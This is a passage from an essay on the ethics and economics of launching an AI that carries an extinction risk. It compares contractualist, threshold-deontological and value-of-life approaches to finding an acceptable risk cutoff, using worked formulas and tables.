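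Some philosophers avoid this by adding up complaints that are similar enough in strength. On Alex Voorhoeve's account, which Curran turns into a test, smaller complaints can together outweigh a larger one only if you could reasonably refuse to bear the smaller burden to save someone else from the larger one. You can't let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never add up to outweigh a death. You can probably refuse to save a stranger if doing so carries a 1% risk of your own death. If so, eight billion complaints about a 1% risk can be added up, and they easily outweigh the loss of one person's leg.

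A contractualist may worry much less than an economist about a remote chance of extinction. In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster killing 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but Curran argues that Arthur must treat the patients. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid such a tiny risk to themselves, so the complaints of the 100 million can't be combined to outweigh a patient's. Arthur also can't tell the patients that other people would have died if he had helped them, because almost certainly nobody would have. This argument depends on the risk being very small, so it doesn't excuse a company for running a 1% risk.

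### Whether the rich gain

A company can tell everyone "this is in your interest" only if it is true for each of them. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so they would be more willing to risk their lives for it than people who are rich or very averse to risk. With γ set to 2, his utility function gives the following cutoffs for a fivefold rise in consumption with no other growth.

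| Consumption per year | Extinction cutoff |
|---|---|
| $12,000 | 42% |
| $20,000 | 24% |
| $40,000 | 12% |
| $100,000 | 4.6% |
| $1 million | 0.5% |

The table stops at $12,000 because the function gives implausible values for poorer people. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since you can't consume if you are dead. With γ at 2, the function doesn't meet this condition below about $11,400, and below about $5,700 it values life as worse than death. Many people live on less than that, and they would rightly disagree that they have nothing to lose.

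If γ is 3, a 1% risk is a bad deal for anyone who consumes more than about $109,000 a year, down from about $460,000, so many well-paid professionals would lose too. The company therefore can't tell everyone that the launch is in their interest, and has to compare people's complaints.

Someone who consumes $1 million a year loses about 0.04 units of expected utility a year from the launch, while someone who consumes $12,000 gains 2.6, nearly 70 times as much. On this comparison, the ex ante contractualist sides with the poorer person, however many millionaires object.

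But a contractualist also has to consider the alternatives. If a government took $48,000 a year from the millionaire and gave it to the person on $12,000, that person would become five times as rich with no risk of extinction. The millionaire would lose about 0.002 units, roughly a nineteenth of the loss from the launch. There aren't enough millionaires to do this for every poor person, so AI could still offer the poor something that sharing existing wealth can't. But a rich country that refuses to share can't easily use other people's poverty to justify risking everyone's life.

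### Whether the young gain as much as the old

Longer lives help the rich as well as the poor, but how much each person gains depends on how long they would live anyway. Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years hides this difference. Steuwer describes a doctor who makes a similar mistake. She must give two unconscious patients the same treatment, although they have different diseases and she doesn't know who has which. If she reasons as if their prospects were identical, she overlooks that whatever helps one will harm the other.

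We can apply Bostrom's simplest model, which compares expected years of life, to someone who has 5 years left and someone who has 60.

| Years left without AI | Cutoff if AI gives 1,400 years | Cutoff if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

Even the younger person gains from accepting a 1% risk if a successful AI adds more than seven months to their life. So a company could tell both of them that launching at a 1% risk was better for them than not launching, provided they valued each year equally.

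They disagree if the AI adds 20 years at a 50% risk. The older person would then expect 12.5 years instead of 5, and the younger person 40 instead of 60. The younger person's loss of 20 years is greater than the older person's gain of 7.5, so the ex ante contractualist forbids the launch. At a 30% risk, the older person gains 12.5 years and the younger person loses 4, so the contractualist allows the launch.

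The conflict is sharper when a delay would make the AI safer, because the old and the sick may not live to see a later launch. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and a successful AI would add 20 years to each life. The person with 5 years left gains 17.5 expected years if the company launches now. The person with 60 years left gains 4.5 if it waits. The strongest complaint is against waiting, even if only one person on Earth is that close to death. Launching now to help that person would add five percentage points to everyone's risk, or 400 million expected deaths.

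Frick faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save twenty, and he concedes that his theory then "goes too far" and thinks we should also consider the total loss of life. Rüger calls this ad hoc, and notes that ex post contractualists could add the same consideration. It seems right to count the 400 million deaths, but doing so uses the kind of sum that contractualism was supposed to replace.

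Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

It isn't obvious that the old are worse off, however. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he thinks their claims are probably equal, since both would have lives of the same length without it. By that standard, an 85-year-old with 5 years left is better off than a 20-year-old with 60, because the older person will live to 90 and the younger only to 80. Bostrom replies that medical progress may let today's young people in rich countries live longer than that, but many people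 in poor countries never reach old age.

### People who would never be born

If the AI kills everyone, billions of people who might have lived will never be born. If Finneron-Burns is right, they have no complaint. By the same reasoning, people who would be born only if the AI succeeded have no complaint if the company never launches it.

Someone born a century from now in a world without AI probably could not complain that a launch would have made them rich. If the company had gone ahead, the launch would have changed whom people met and when they had children, so that person would probably never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

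Curran sets the problem aside and assumes that future people have ordinary claims on us. Even then, someone whose life depends on humanity surviving the launch has only a 1% chance of losing that life, the same as someone alive today. If we compare people one at a time, it makes no difference whether there are a thousand future people or 500 trillion.

Parfit's reason for caring about the last survivors of a war therefore doesn't count in this comparison. But Scanlon applies his test only to what we owe to each other, and Frick thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Someone who agrees with both could accept that the launch was justifiable to every living person and still think it wrong to risk the end of humanity.

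## Whether large enough benefits can override the right

*Deontology and the Arbitrary* (Ellis 1992) describes a case in which terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you murder an innocent stranger. Many people who would refuse to kill the stranger to save one hostage would do it to save all 400. These people are threshold deontologists, who think we may override a constraint only when enough is at stake.

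An AI company could accept that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of death and admit that nobody consented to the risk. It might still argue that AI could save so many lives that the benefits override the right.

### Emergencies

The main alternative for a deontologist is absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) links it to Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The saying is usually an exaggeration, but it applies literally to extinction. If torturing one innocent person were the only way to find a device that would kill everyone on Earth, an absolutist would have to let everyone die, including the person they refused to torture.

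Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a moral rule to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality, so that people in them just act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both answers as evasions. This seems fair, since a government might have to decide what it may do to prevent extinction.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore is the best-known defender of thresholds. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, explains that Moore compares a constraint to a dam. The water behind it is the harm that would follow from respecting the constraint, and it spills over only once it reaches the top. Moore sets the threshold very high. In his view, almost none of the decisions facing an Israeli security interrogator, and perhaps none, would justify torturing an innocent person.

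Thomas Nagel thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person deliberately unless that is the only way to prevent some very large evil, such as the deaths of fifty innocent people. In another passage that Cook quotes, Nagel says the reasons for breaking a constraint must be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

Michael Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other ways of fighting back, but not later, once it had more options. He called the early period a "supreme emergency", which requires a danger that is close and far worse than an ordinary defeat. He also thought leaders who do terrible things for good enough reasons still have "dirty hands", because they have wronged their victims even if they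 made the right choice. *Torture and the Problem of Dirty Hands* applies this idea to officials in democracies who must decide whether to torture a suspect.

The idea of dirty hands is harder to apply to an AI company. Nobody would be left to hold the company to account if its gamble failed, and people would probably praise it rather than blame it if the gamble succeeded.

### Thresholds in cost-benefit analysis

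Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, try to add thresholds to cost-benefit analysis, so that an act that infringes a moral constraint is allowed only if its benefits pass a threshold set by a mathematical function. They apply this method to terrorism, free speech, discrimination, contracts and legal paternalism. Ordinary welfare economics needs this change because it gives no weight of its own to a rule against harming people, as Zamir and Medina (2017) point out in *Deontological Morality and Economic Analysis of Law*.

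The threshold can be additive or multiplying. Let *H* be the number of lives an act takes and *B* the number it saves. An additive threshold *T* allows the act if

*B* − *H* > *T*

and a multiplying threshold *K* allows it if

*B* > *K* × *H*

The two rules can give the same result when there is one victim. If *T* is 49 and *K* is 50, both allow killing one person only to save more than fifty. But if an act kills a thousand people, the additive rule requires saving at least 1,050, while the multiplying rule requires saving more than 50,000.

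This difference is enormous for extinction. An additive threshold of 49 would allow the plain case's 80 million expected deaths if the AI saved 80 million and 50 people on average. The constraint would then do almost nothing for the eight billion people it is supposed to protect. A multiplying threshold keeps its strength, because every additional victim raises the number of lives that the act must save. (It is one form of what philosophers call a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a stronger justification.)

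### Which benefits count

Everyone who accepts a threshold agrees that preventing deaths can count towards it, but making people richer is different. Alexander (2000) writes in *Deontology at the Threshold* that Moore gives special importance to averting horrible consequences, rather than "merely making people quite well off". Killing a stranger so that a billion comfortable people could each have a larger kitchen would be monstrous, and it would be just as bad for ten billion. Similarly, in Scanlon's example, the enjoyment of television viewers never adds up to a reason to leave a man in agony.

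Economists can include this in their formula by excluding some benefits before comparing the rest with the threshold. In their work on free speech, Zamir and Medina consider excluding small harms and mere offence when a government wants to justify censorship. An AI company would likewise have to exclude the extra consumption of people who already have enough.

The plain case involves more than that, however, because higher incomes would also save the lives of some very poor children. Those lives count, so the company should work out how many deaths the extra income would prevent and ignore its other benefits. Preventing those deaths is a much smaller benefit than the one in Jones's models.

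Cures for diseases seem to count fully toward overriding the right, though one might object that ordinary illness isn't an emergency. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* argues that someone who accepts thresholds need not support the death penalty even if it is proven to deter murder, partly because executions are a distinctive wrong. Many deontologists would agree that a state may not kill people to lower the murder rate just because this would save lives on balance. But a child who dies of malaria loses as much as one who dies in a bombing, so it would be odd to ignore the first child only because malaria is familiar.

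A better reason to be careful with cures is that Nagel allows a killing only if it is the *only* way to prevent the evil, and researchers also cure diseases without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine would have cured someone in time, the company can't count that person as saved by the launch.

Longer life is the hardest benefit to classify. An AI that stopped ageing would save an 85-year-old from imminent death. It would also give a healthy 20-year-old a thousand more years, which nobody has ever had. We could see this as preventing a death or as improving an already fortunate life. On the second view, it is more like a consumption gain, such as a larger kitchen. Most people would probably put it somewhere in between.

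### An illustration

We can use the multiplying rule to find an extinction cutoff. The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has established the right value of *K*. We also assume that we may multiply deaths by their probability, which some deontologists reject.

Let *x* be the chance that the AI kills everyone and *s* the share of humanity whose lives it saves if it succeeds. Out of *N* people, the launch takes *xN* lives on average and saves (1 − *x*)*sN*. The rule allows it if

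(1 − *x*) × *s* > *K* × *x*

which gives

cutoff = *s*/(*s* + *K*)

If success saved everyone from an early death, *s* would be 1. If the AI only brought cures forward by ten years, it could save at most the people who would die in those years, or about 620 million at the present rate. For poverty, suppose higher incomes prevented five million deaths a year for twenty years.

| What success does | *s* | Cutoff if *K* = 10 | Cutoff if *K* = 50 | Cutoff if *K* = 100 |
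|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves everyone from an early death | 1 | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.99% |
| Prevents all deaths for ten years | 0.078 | 0.77% | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| Saves 100 million people from poverty | 0.0125 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Only makes comfortable people richer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jones's planner, with γ at 2, would accept a risk of nearly 12% for fivefold consumption. A threshold deontologist who counted just the 100 million lives would accept the plain case's 1% risk only if *K* was about 1.2 or less, which would make the constraint very weak. If the higher consumption saved no lives, they would refuse any risk, whatever the value of *K*.

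That last result is too strict if it applies to every risk. A power station that only makes comfortable people richer may still kill someone, and so may a van delivering furniture. A threshold deontologist therefore also needs a way to permit very small risks, perhaps one of the probability limits deontologists have proposed for driving. Such a limit would raise the zero in the table slightly, to something like Häggström's 10⁻³⁰.

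Nagel's fifty may be too high for a launch, because it applies to deliberate killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deontologists forbid intending to kill innocent people but think good consequences might justify an act that only risks killing them. The company doesn't want anyone to die and gains nothing from their deaths, whereas the person who kills the stranger for the hijackers needs the stranger dead. This difference is a reason to choose a lower *K*, perhaps 10 or less, though a company that knowingly takes a large risk isn't excused just because it hopes no one dies.

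The cutoff also depends on whether we count lives or years of life. The table counts each life once, however long it lasts. If we count years instead, Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans raise the cutoff for *K* = 100 from about 1% to 25%. Someone who regards centuries of extra life as a luxury will prefer to count lives, but Bostrom's patient wants those years and will not.

Protection from other catastrophes needs a different formula. Suppose an asteroid were certain to kill everyone and an AI had an even chance of stopping it, but would otherwise kill everyone first. With *K* at 100, the formula would forbid a launch, though nobody could lose more than a little time by it. The mistake is to count people as killed by the AI when the asteroid would have killed them anyway. If *q* is the chance of extinction without the AI, and a successful AI removes that danger, the launch saves people with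 probability (1 − *x*)*q* and kills people who would have lived with probability *x*(1 − *q*). The cutoff is then

*q*/(*q* + *K*(1 − *q*))

The highest acceptable risk from AI rises to 100% when extinction is otherwise certain, as it should. When *q* is 2% and *K* is 50, it is 0.04%. We would then have to reject an AI that would lower the chance of extinction from 2% to 0.1%, because the remaining risk would come from us rather than from nature.

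This seems wrong. A constraint against killing is supposed to protect people, and in this case everyone is safer if the launch goes ahead. Requiring fifty lives saved for each life taken makes sense when the person who dies is a stranger sacrificed for others, but not when the same people face both dangers. If AI would clearly lower everyone's chance of dying in an extinction, *K* should be close to 1 and the cutoff close to *q*. For this one benefit, the threshold deontologist would give nearly the same answer as Aaronson does when he defends his 2%.

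### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Ellis doubts that anyone can justify a threshold at all. He thinks its defenders seem committed to four claims that can't all be true:

1. There is some number of lives at which the murder becomes right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

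He argues that the choice is arbitrary because a deontologist thinks murder is wrong in itself, whereas saving the hostages matters as an outcome. We don't know how much of one is worth how much of the other. But when a driver speeds to get a heart attack patient to hospital, we have some idea how to compare the danger with the reason for it, because speed limits exist to protect life and limb and the driver is also trying to save a life.

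A common reply is that the boundary is vague. Nobody can name the exact point where red becomes orange, but some colours are clearly red. Ellis answers that we at least agree roughly where red becomes orange. With murder, a range of 50 to 60 lives is no less arbitrary than a threshold of exactly 56, because nobody can explain why the range shouldn't be 7 to 20.

Cook also prefers a range to a single number. On his account, killing one person might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50, optional between 50 and 100, and required above that. He would find the range by appealing democratically to people's considered moral intuitions. Alexander objects that even if nearly everyone chose 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why their intuition should decide the matter. Cook replies that the theory is only meant to organise common-sense morality, so he can take those intuitions for granted.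 This is a modest defence, because we could learn from a survey what most people would accept from an AI company, but not whether they were right to accept it.

Ellis's own solution is to treat moral requirements more like laws. A legislature that wanted to allow killing in extreme cases would use the law's purpose to work out roughly where the limit should be, then choose a point within that range. The exact point would be arbitrary, but nobody would mind, just as nobody thinks there is a deep reason for a speed limit of 70 rather than 69. This suits AI quite well. A regulator could decide that 10% is far too high for a law meant to protect people's lives, then choose 1% or 0.1%, without having to discover that the true cutoff is 0.99%. The drawback for a deontologist is that Ellis gives up the idea that acts are wrong simply because of what they are.

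The choice of *K* matters in practice. For an AI that saved everyone, raising *K* from 10 to 100 lowers the cutoff from 9% to 1%, and the median risk estimates from the AI researchers in Jones's survey fall within or just above that range. This weakness isn't specific to deontology, since Jones's cutoffs depend at least as much on γ, which economists can't measure well either. The uncertainty about *K* also doesn't matter for an AI that only makes comfortable people richer, because *s* is then zero.

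Another objection is that a multiplying threshold is really consequentialism with a heavier penalty for killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a sliding scale may always give the same answers as a form of consequentialism that weights an agent's own acts more heavily. Saul Smilansky thinks a person who sometimes follows constraints and sometimes follows consequences is a pluralist. Shelly Kagan, by contrast, calls anyone who accepts some constraints a deontologist, and Cook agrees as long as the thresholds are very high. The label matters far less to the people at risk than the fact that the rule gives no weight to other people's luxuries. Jones's planner would have accepted the launch partly because of those luxuries.

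### Odd results near the threshold

Alexander also tried to show that thresholds lead to strange behaviour when the numbers are close to them. His examples, which Cook discusses at length, assume that the police may torture one innocent person to save at least 100 lives.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages, each with a bomb. The police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police have to stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook answers that they should judge the torture as a whole and continue, because it will save all 100. He adds that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing the locations of fifty hostages, the torture would never have been permissible. By the same standard, if a company launched an AI to cure every disease and it cured only half of them, the launch might turn out to have been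 wrong. No company could apply that standard in advance, so it would have to go by the number of lives it could reasonably expect to save.

In a second example, the terrorist has only 99 hostages. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which raises the number to 100 and allows them to start the torture. An AI company could do something similar. Suppose *K* is 100, the launch carries a 0.5% risk, and half of humanity will die early without it. The cutoff is then just under 0.5%, so the company may not launch. But if the company bought and suppressed an ordinary treatment that another 1% of people needed, the cutoff would rise above 0.5% and the launch would be allowed.

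Cook replies that tricking the man was wrong in the first place. You can't normally break one constraint to get permission to break another, though Cook would allow it if a million lives were at stake. This answers the case of the company that buries a treatment. It helps less when companies do nothing so blatant and simply stop working on ordinary drugs because AI is a better investment. More people would then depend on the AI, and the case for launching it would get stronger without anyone having decided to endanger them.

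In Alexander's last example, the police aren't sure that torturing one of a terrorist's two innocent siblings will be enough to make him talk, so they torture both to save 100 people. The threshold allowed them to torture only one person, so it is unclear whose rights they violated. The same puzzle arises if two companies each launch an AI that has a 0.6% risk of killing everyone and would save everyone if it succeeded. With *K* at 100, each launch is within the cutoff of 0.99%, but together they carry a risk of 1.2% to save the same people. If one company launches earlier, the later one is fairly clearly in the wrong, because its launch saves no additional lives. If they launch on the same day, it is hard to say which of them has done wrong. They could avoid the problem by agreeing that only one would launch, so a company that refused even to discuss this would have a poor excuse.

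### Preventing extinction as the emergency

The company's opponents can appeal to an emergency with at least as much justification as the company, though most of this discussion has assumed that the company is the one doing so. If anything can override ordinary constraints, preventing everyone's death can, and a 1% risk of extinction means 1.6 million times as many expected deaths as Nagel's fifty. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of those deaths will put the stakes even higher.

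Governments also need much less justification than this to stop a launch. Thresholds apply to permissions as well as prohibitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a person's freedom to pursue their own projects can give way when the results would be terrible enough. A company's freedom to sell a product is a far weaker barrier than a person's right not to be killed. A government doesn't have to show that banning the product will save fifty lives for each contract it cancels, though the ban may do a lot of harm by delaying cures.

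The argument is dangerous because a government could use it to justify more than bans, such as reading everyone's messages or jailing engineers without trial. It could even seem to justify murder. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 160 million saves fifty lives on average, so anyone who multiplied tiny probabilities by eight billion could convince themselves that almost any crime was justified.

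Nagel's conditions are a good defence against this. Someone who attacked a researcher would have no good evidence that the attack would prevent an extinction, since other people could continue the work. Nor would the attack be a last resort while laws and treaties were still possible. The reasons for it would be neither overpoweringly weighty nor extremely certain. But a company that wants to launch has to meet the same conditions. If it treats a small chance of saving billions as an emergency that overrides everyone's rights, it can't object when its opponents reason the same way about a small chance of losing them.

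A company could still argue that it must launch first because a less careful rival will otherwise launch something worse. Suppose the rival's AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a successful launch by the first company would reliably prevent that. With *K* at 10, the first company could accept a risk of up to 2.4% from its own launch. If *K* should be close to 1 when the same people face both dangers, it could accept nearly 20%. This is probably the strongest appeal to a threshold that a developer can make, because the benefit is the survival of the people it puts at risk. But the argument depends on having no other way to stop the rival. If the rival is racing for the same reason, each company creates the emergency that the other cites, and both would lose the excuse if a government could stop them both.

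## Whether refusing to name a price still sets one

A government that calls human survival priceless still has to allow an AI launch or stop it. Stopping it keeps people poorer, and some die of diseases that AI might have cured, while allowing it exposes everyone to the risk of extinction. Many economists conclude that whoever makes this choice has put a price on lives, and that refusing to state the price only hides it from people who might want to dispute it.

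### The crews who counted for nothing

Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces this reply to a planning fiasco at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage for a fixed budget. They gave no weight to the lives of the crews, because they saw no way to put a number on them. Their best plan was to overwhelm Soviet defences with cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The plan infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of whom were former pilots.

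Leaving crews out of the sum counted their lives as zero, though the analysts didn't believe they were worthless. Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, suggested finding the most equipment the Air Force would sacrifice to save a man, and using that as the value of his life. He granted that lives and dollars are in many ways incommensurable, but "unfortunately the planners must compare them". A few months later, he and several colleagues wrote that any choice among bombing plans "implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars".

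The fiasco is better evidence against leaving lives out of a calculation than against refusing to calculate. A general who chose bombers by judgement alone might have taken good care of his crews, but he would still have had to decide how many planes to give up for their safety.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) why judgement alone can go wrong. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers will send small change. If hospitals will get slightly worse without a new sales tax and a few more patients will die, hardly anyone is moved. A regulator who relied on sympathy would neglect these patients, who are just as real as the girl, because nobody knows who they are.

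In *Choice Cuts*, a published debate about cost-benefit analysis, the economist Kerry Smith gives the example of a limit on American lorry drivers' daily working hours. The limit makes the roads safer if drivers use the extra time to sleep, but it also cuts their pay, which some need for their families' health insurance. Setting any limit, or none, trades safety against income.

Banzhaf reports a related argument from the economist Kip Viscusi, who began his career by criticising official studies of American dams. Those studies favoured building partly because they left out ecological damage that was hard to price. Viscusi thinks pricing health and long life gets them counted in decisions where they might otherwise be ignored.

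### What a missing price can cost

Economists often support this reply with *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), a survey of cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The typical cost depended heavily on the kind of intervention.

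| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2.8 million |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Such differences are hard to defend if the aim is to save lives. At median costs, the $2.8 million that buys one year of life through toxin control would buy 147 years through medicine. A government that refuses, out of respect for life, to compare the two may let people die whom it could have saved with the same money.

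However, Tengs and colleagues included any strategy that lowers the chance of early death, whether or not anyone adopted it, so their figures don't show that governments waste money on this scale. A $10 billion measure could appear in the data even if every government had sensibly rejected it.

Stating a price doesn't guarantee consistency either. Vaupel (1981) examined 35 policy analyses, 24 of which put an explicit dollar value on lives. Analysts who chose a single figure put it anywhere from $55,000 to $7 million. Most of the 24 analyses used the earnings a person would lose by dying, which makes a retired person worth almost nothing. An economist can reply that anyone could at least read these prices and object to them. That is a good reason to be open about prices, but it doesn't show that naming one improves decisions.

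### "Priceless"

The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue against pricing lives and nature in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002) and their book *Priceless*. In their debate with Smith, they point out that almost nobody has a price for their family, religion or health. They think demanding one reduces such values "to the level of cheeseburgers and fries".

Smith agrees that people don't put money values on the things that matter most to them, but says they still make choices about them. For example, few parents with children at college drive new cars. He also insists that cost-benefit analysis is one source of information and should never be the only basis for a decision.

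Ackerman and Heinzerling doubt the information too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued each death that cleaner air prevented at about $6 million in the dollars of the time. That figure came from the extra wages that blue-collar workers supposedly earned for dangerous jobs in the 1970s and early 1980s. Many of those workers needed the job and didn't fully understand the risk, and it is unclear what we can learn from their wages about how much the public now wants clean air.

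Asking people directly what they would pay doesn't solve the problem. Many will offer nothing for cleaner air because they hope others will pay for it. The economist Amartya Sen observed that anyone whose offer doesn't depend on what others are paying has probably misunderstood the question. The difficulty is worse for extinction, which no one person could pay to prevent.

Ackerman and Heinzerling's best argument is that money saved on toxin control would not go to clinics, although comparisons like those drawn from the Tengs survey suggest it would. Industry pays most of the cost of environmental rules, they argue, so if a government drops an expensive rule, the company keeps the money, pollutes more and reports higher profits. They accept that resources are limited at some point, but think a rich country could protect both health and nature by giving up useless missiles or tax cuts for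 millionaires.

This is a strong objection to the claim that unpriced rules cause deaths, because they do so only if somebody would have spent the money on saving lives. It gives less support to banning the AI in the plain case. There, the AI would make the whole world five times richer, which no government could do by cancelling missiles, and the benefits would go straight to everyone, including people who can't afford medicine.

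They also say that the tables economists use to show how wasteful regulations are contain many factual errors. For example, the think tank NCPA published figures from a later study of 185 measures, reporting that seat belts on 3% of school buses cost $1.6 million a year, save one child's life a year, and cost $2.8 million per year of life saved. These figures can't all be right, because at that rate $1.6 million buys about seven months of life, but a child who survives a crash has decades left. The mistake may be in NCPA's account rather than the study, but a reader who trusted it would think the belts were a very poor use of money.

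Ackerman and Heinzerling's charge that pricing always favours less protection is weaker. Smith notes that the EPA's analysis found the benefits of the Clean Air Act amendments exceeded their costs by $52 billion in 2000. Ackerman and Heinzerling answer that the Bush administration ignored this result and attacked the Act anyway, which is a complaint about the administration more than about pricing. Jones also puts a price on lives, and he finds that higher consumption alone justifies little extinction risk when γ is 2 or more.

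### From a refusal to a price

To find the price implied by a choice, an observer divides the benefit by the risk. Suppose a launch carries a 1% risk of death and offers each person a gain worth $200,000. The price is then

$200,000 / 0.01 = $20 million

Someone who refuses the launch values each life at $20 million or more, and someone who accepts it values each life at $20 million or less. The answer is the same for all of humanity, because a total gain of $1,600 trillion divided by 80 million expected deaths is also $20 million. (Strictly, people enjoy the gain only if they survive, which lowers the figure to $19.8 million.)

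A single choice therefore gives only a limit on one side. According to Banzhaf, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, found several such limits in public decisions. The Air Force instructed pilots in its manual when to abandon a faulty plane instead of trying to land it, which saved pilots but lost aircraft. Carlson calculated that this policy valued a pilot's life at $270,000 or more. The Air Force also paid for an ejection capsule for its B-58 bomber, at an initial estimate of $80 million. That decision implied a minimum value per life of between $1.17 million and $9 million, depending on how far costs overran and how many pilots the capsule saved. The two results are consistent, since a life worth $9 million is also worth more than $270,000.

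Accepting a risk, by contrast, sets an upper limit on the value placed on the lives lost. Carlson noted that some dams were expected to kill more people than they would save from floods, and the authorities still built them for the electricity and irrigation. They must have valued the lives lost at no more than those benefits.

Many choices can narrow the range, as long as they fit together. A person might answer four offers as follows.

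| Risk of death | Gain | Answer | Value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | Refuse | At least $20 million |
| 0.8% | $200,000 | Refuse | At least $25 million |
| 0.5% | $200,000 | Accept | At most $40 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | Accept | At most $10 million |

The first three answers imply a value of life between $25 million and $40 million, but the fourth does not. This person may be confused, or may reasonably want more money per unit of risk as the risk grows. In the second case, no single price per unit of risk applies to both a roofer's wages and a 1% chance of death.

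With Jones's figures and γ at 2, the gain in the plain case is worth much more than $200,000 to an average American. A fivefold rise in consumption adds 0.8 units of utility a year, which is worth about $32,000 at today's consumption, or $1.3 million over 40 years. Refusing that gain to avoid a 1% risk implies a price of at least about $127 million per life. An economist who uses a VSL of $10 million will think this is a serious mistake.

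But the $127 million measures the value of a life only if nothing except deaths and consumption influenced the choice. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths might value each life at $10 million and still refuse because of the further loss. Carlson noticed a similar problem with his pilots. Part of what the Air Force paid for its ejection capsule may have bought morale, because crews could see that their commanders valued them.

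The observer also has to know what odds the person had in mind. Suppose the observer thinks the risk is 1%, but a woman who refuses the $200,000 offer thinks it is 20%. At her odds, refusing implies only that she values each life at $0.8 million or more, which is less than a tenth of the usual VSL. She may value life just as the observer does and refuse only because she thinks AI is more dangerous.

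### When no risk is small enough

Even an observer who gets the odds right must make two assumptions about a person's preferences to infer a price from her choices. The first is that her preferences are complete, meaning that she can compare any two options. If she can't rank a gamble against safety, refusing the gamble shows only that she had to choose something.

The second assumption is continuity. Suppose a rich world is better than today's, and today's is better than extinction. Continuity means that some risk of extinction is small enough to be worth taking to reach the rich world.

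These two assumptions guarantee that she has an extinction cutoff, even if she has never thought about it. At zero risk she prefers the gamble, since she is certain to get the rich world, and at 100% she prefers today's world. The gamble gets worse as the risk rises, and she can compare it with today's world at every level of risk, so her preference must switch somewhere. Continuity ensures that the switch comes above zero. An observer could find the cutoff by offering her enough gambles.

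Lexical priority rejects continuity. A person who ranks survival first can compare any two options, but she accepts riches only if they add no risk of extinction at all. The economists' reply therefore doesn't show that she is inconsistent. No finite price fits her choices, and she can agree that she treats extinction as infinitely worse than poverty.

This escape has a serious drawback, because any difference in extinction risk, however tiny, then decides the choice. Suppose a minister can afford either to feed every hungry child in the country or to buy a better telescope for spotting asteroids, which would lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. That reduction would prevent 0.008 deaths on average. If preventing extinction comes before everything else, the minister has to buy the telescope.

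She could avoid this result by ranking every death alongside extinction and putting only consumption second. The minister would then feed the children if that prevented more deaths. But nobody could drive a lorry full of books or pianos, because somebody might die on the road and the cargo would save no lives. Consumption could decide a choice only when two options carried exactly the same risk of death, which almost never happens.

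The rule is also impossible to apply. A new school might produce the engineer who prevents an extinction or the one who causes it, and no one can compare those probabilities to within one part in a trillion. If a difference that small determines the right choice, the minister has to make decisions about schools by guessing which probability is higher.

### Ignoring the smallest risks

Someone who gives survival lexical priority might still ignore differences in risk below some limit. Häggström treats a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation in roughly this way, though he doesn't give survival that priority. A limit makes sense as a matter of knowledge, because nobody can measure differences that small.

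How the limit works matters a great deal. Suppose a government ignores differences in extinction risk below one in a million and has three policies to choose from:

- Policy A adds no risk and gives people an income of $50,000.
- Policy B adds a risk of 0.6 in a million and gives them $51,000.
- Policy C adds a risk of 1.2 in a million and gives them $52,000.

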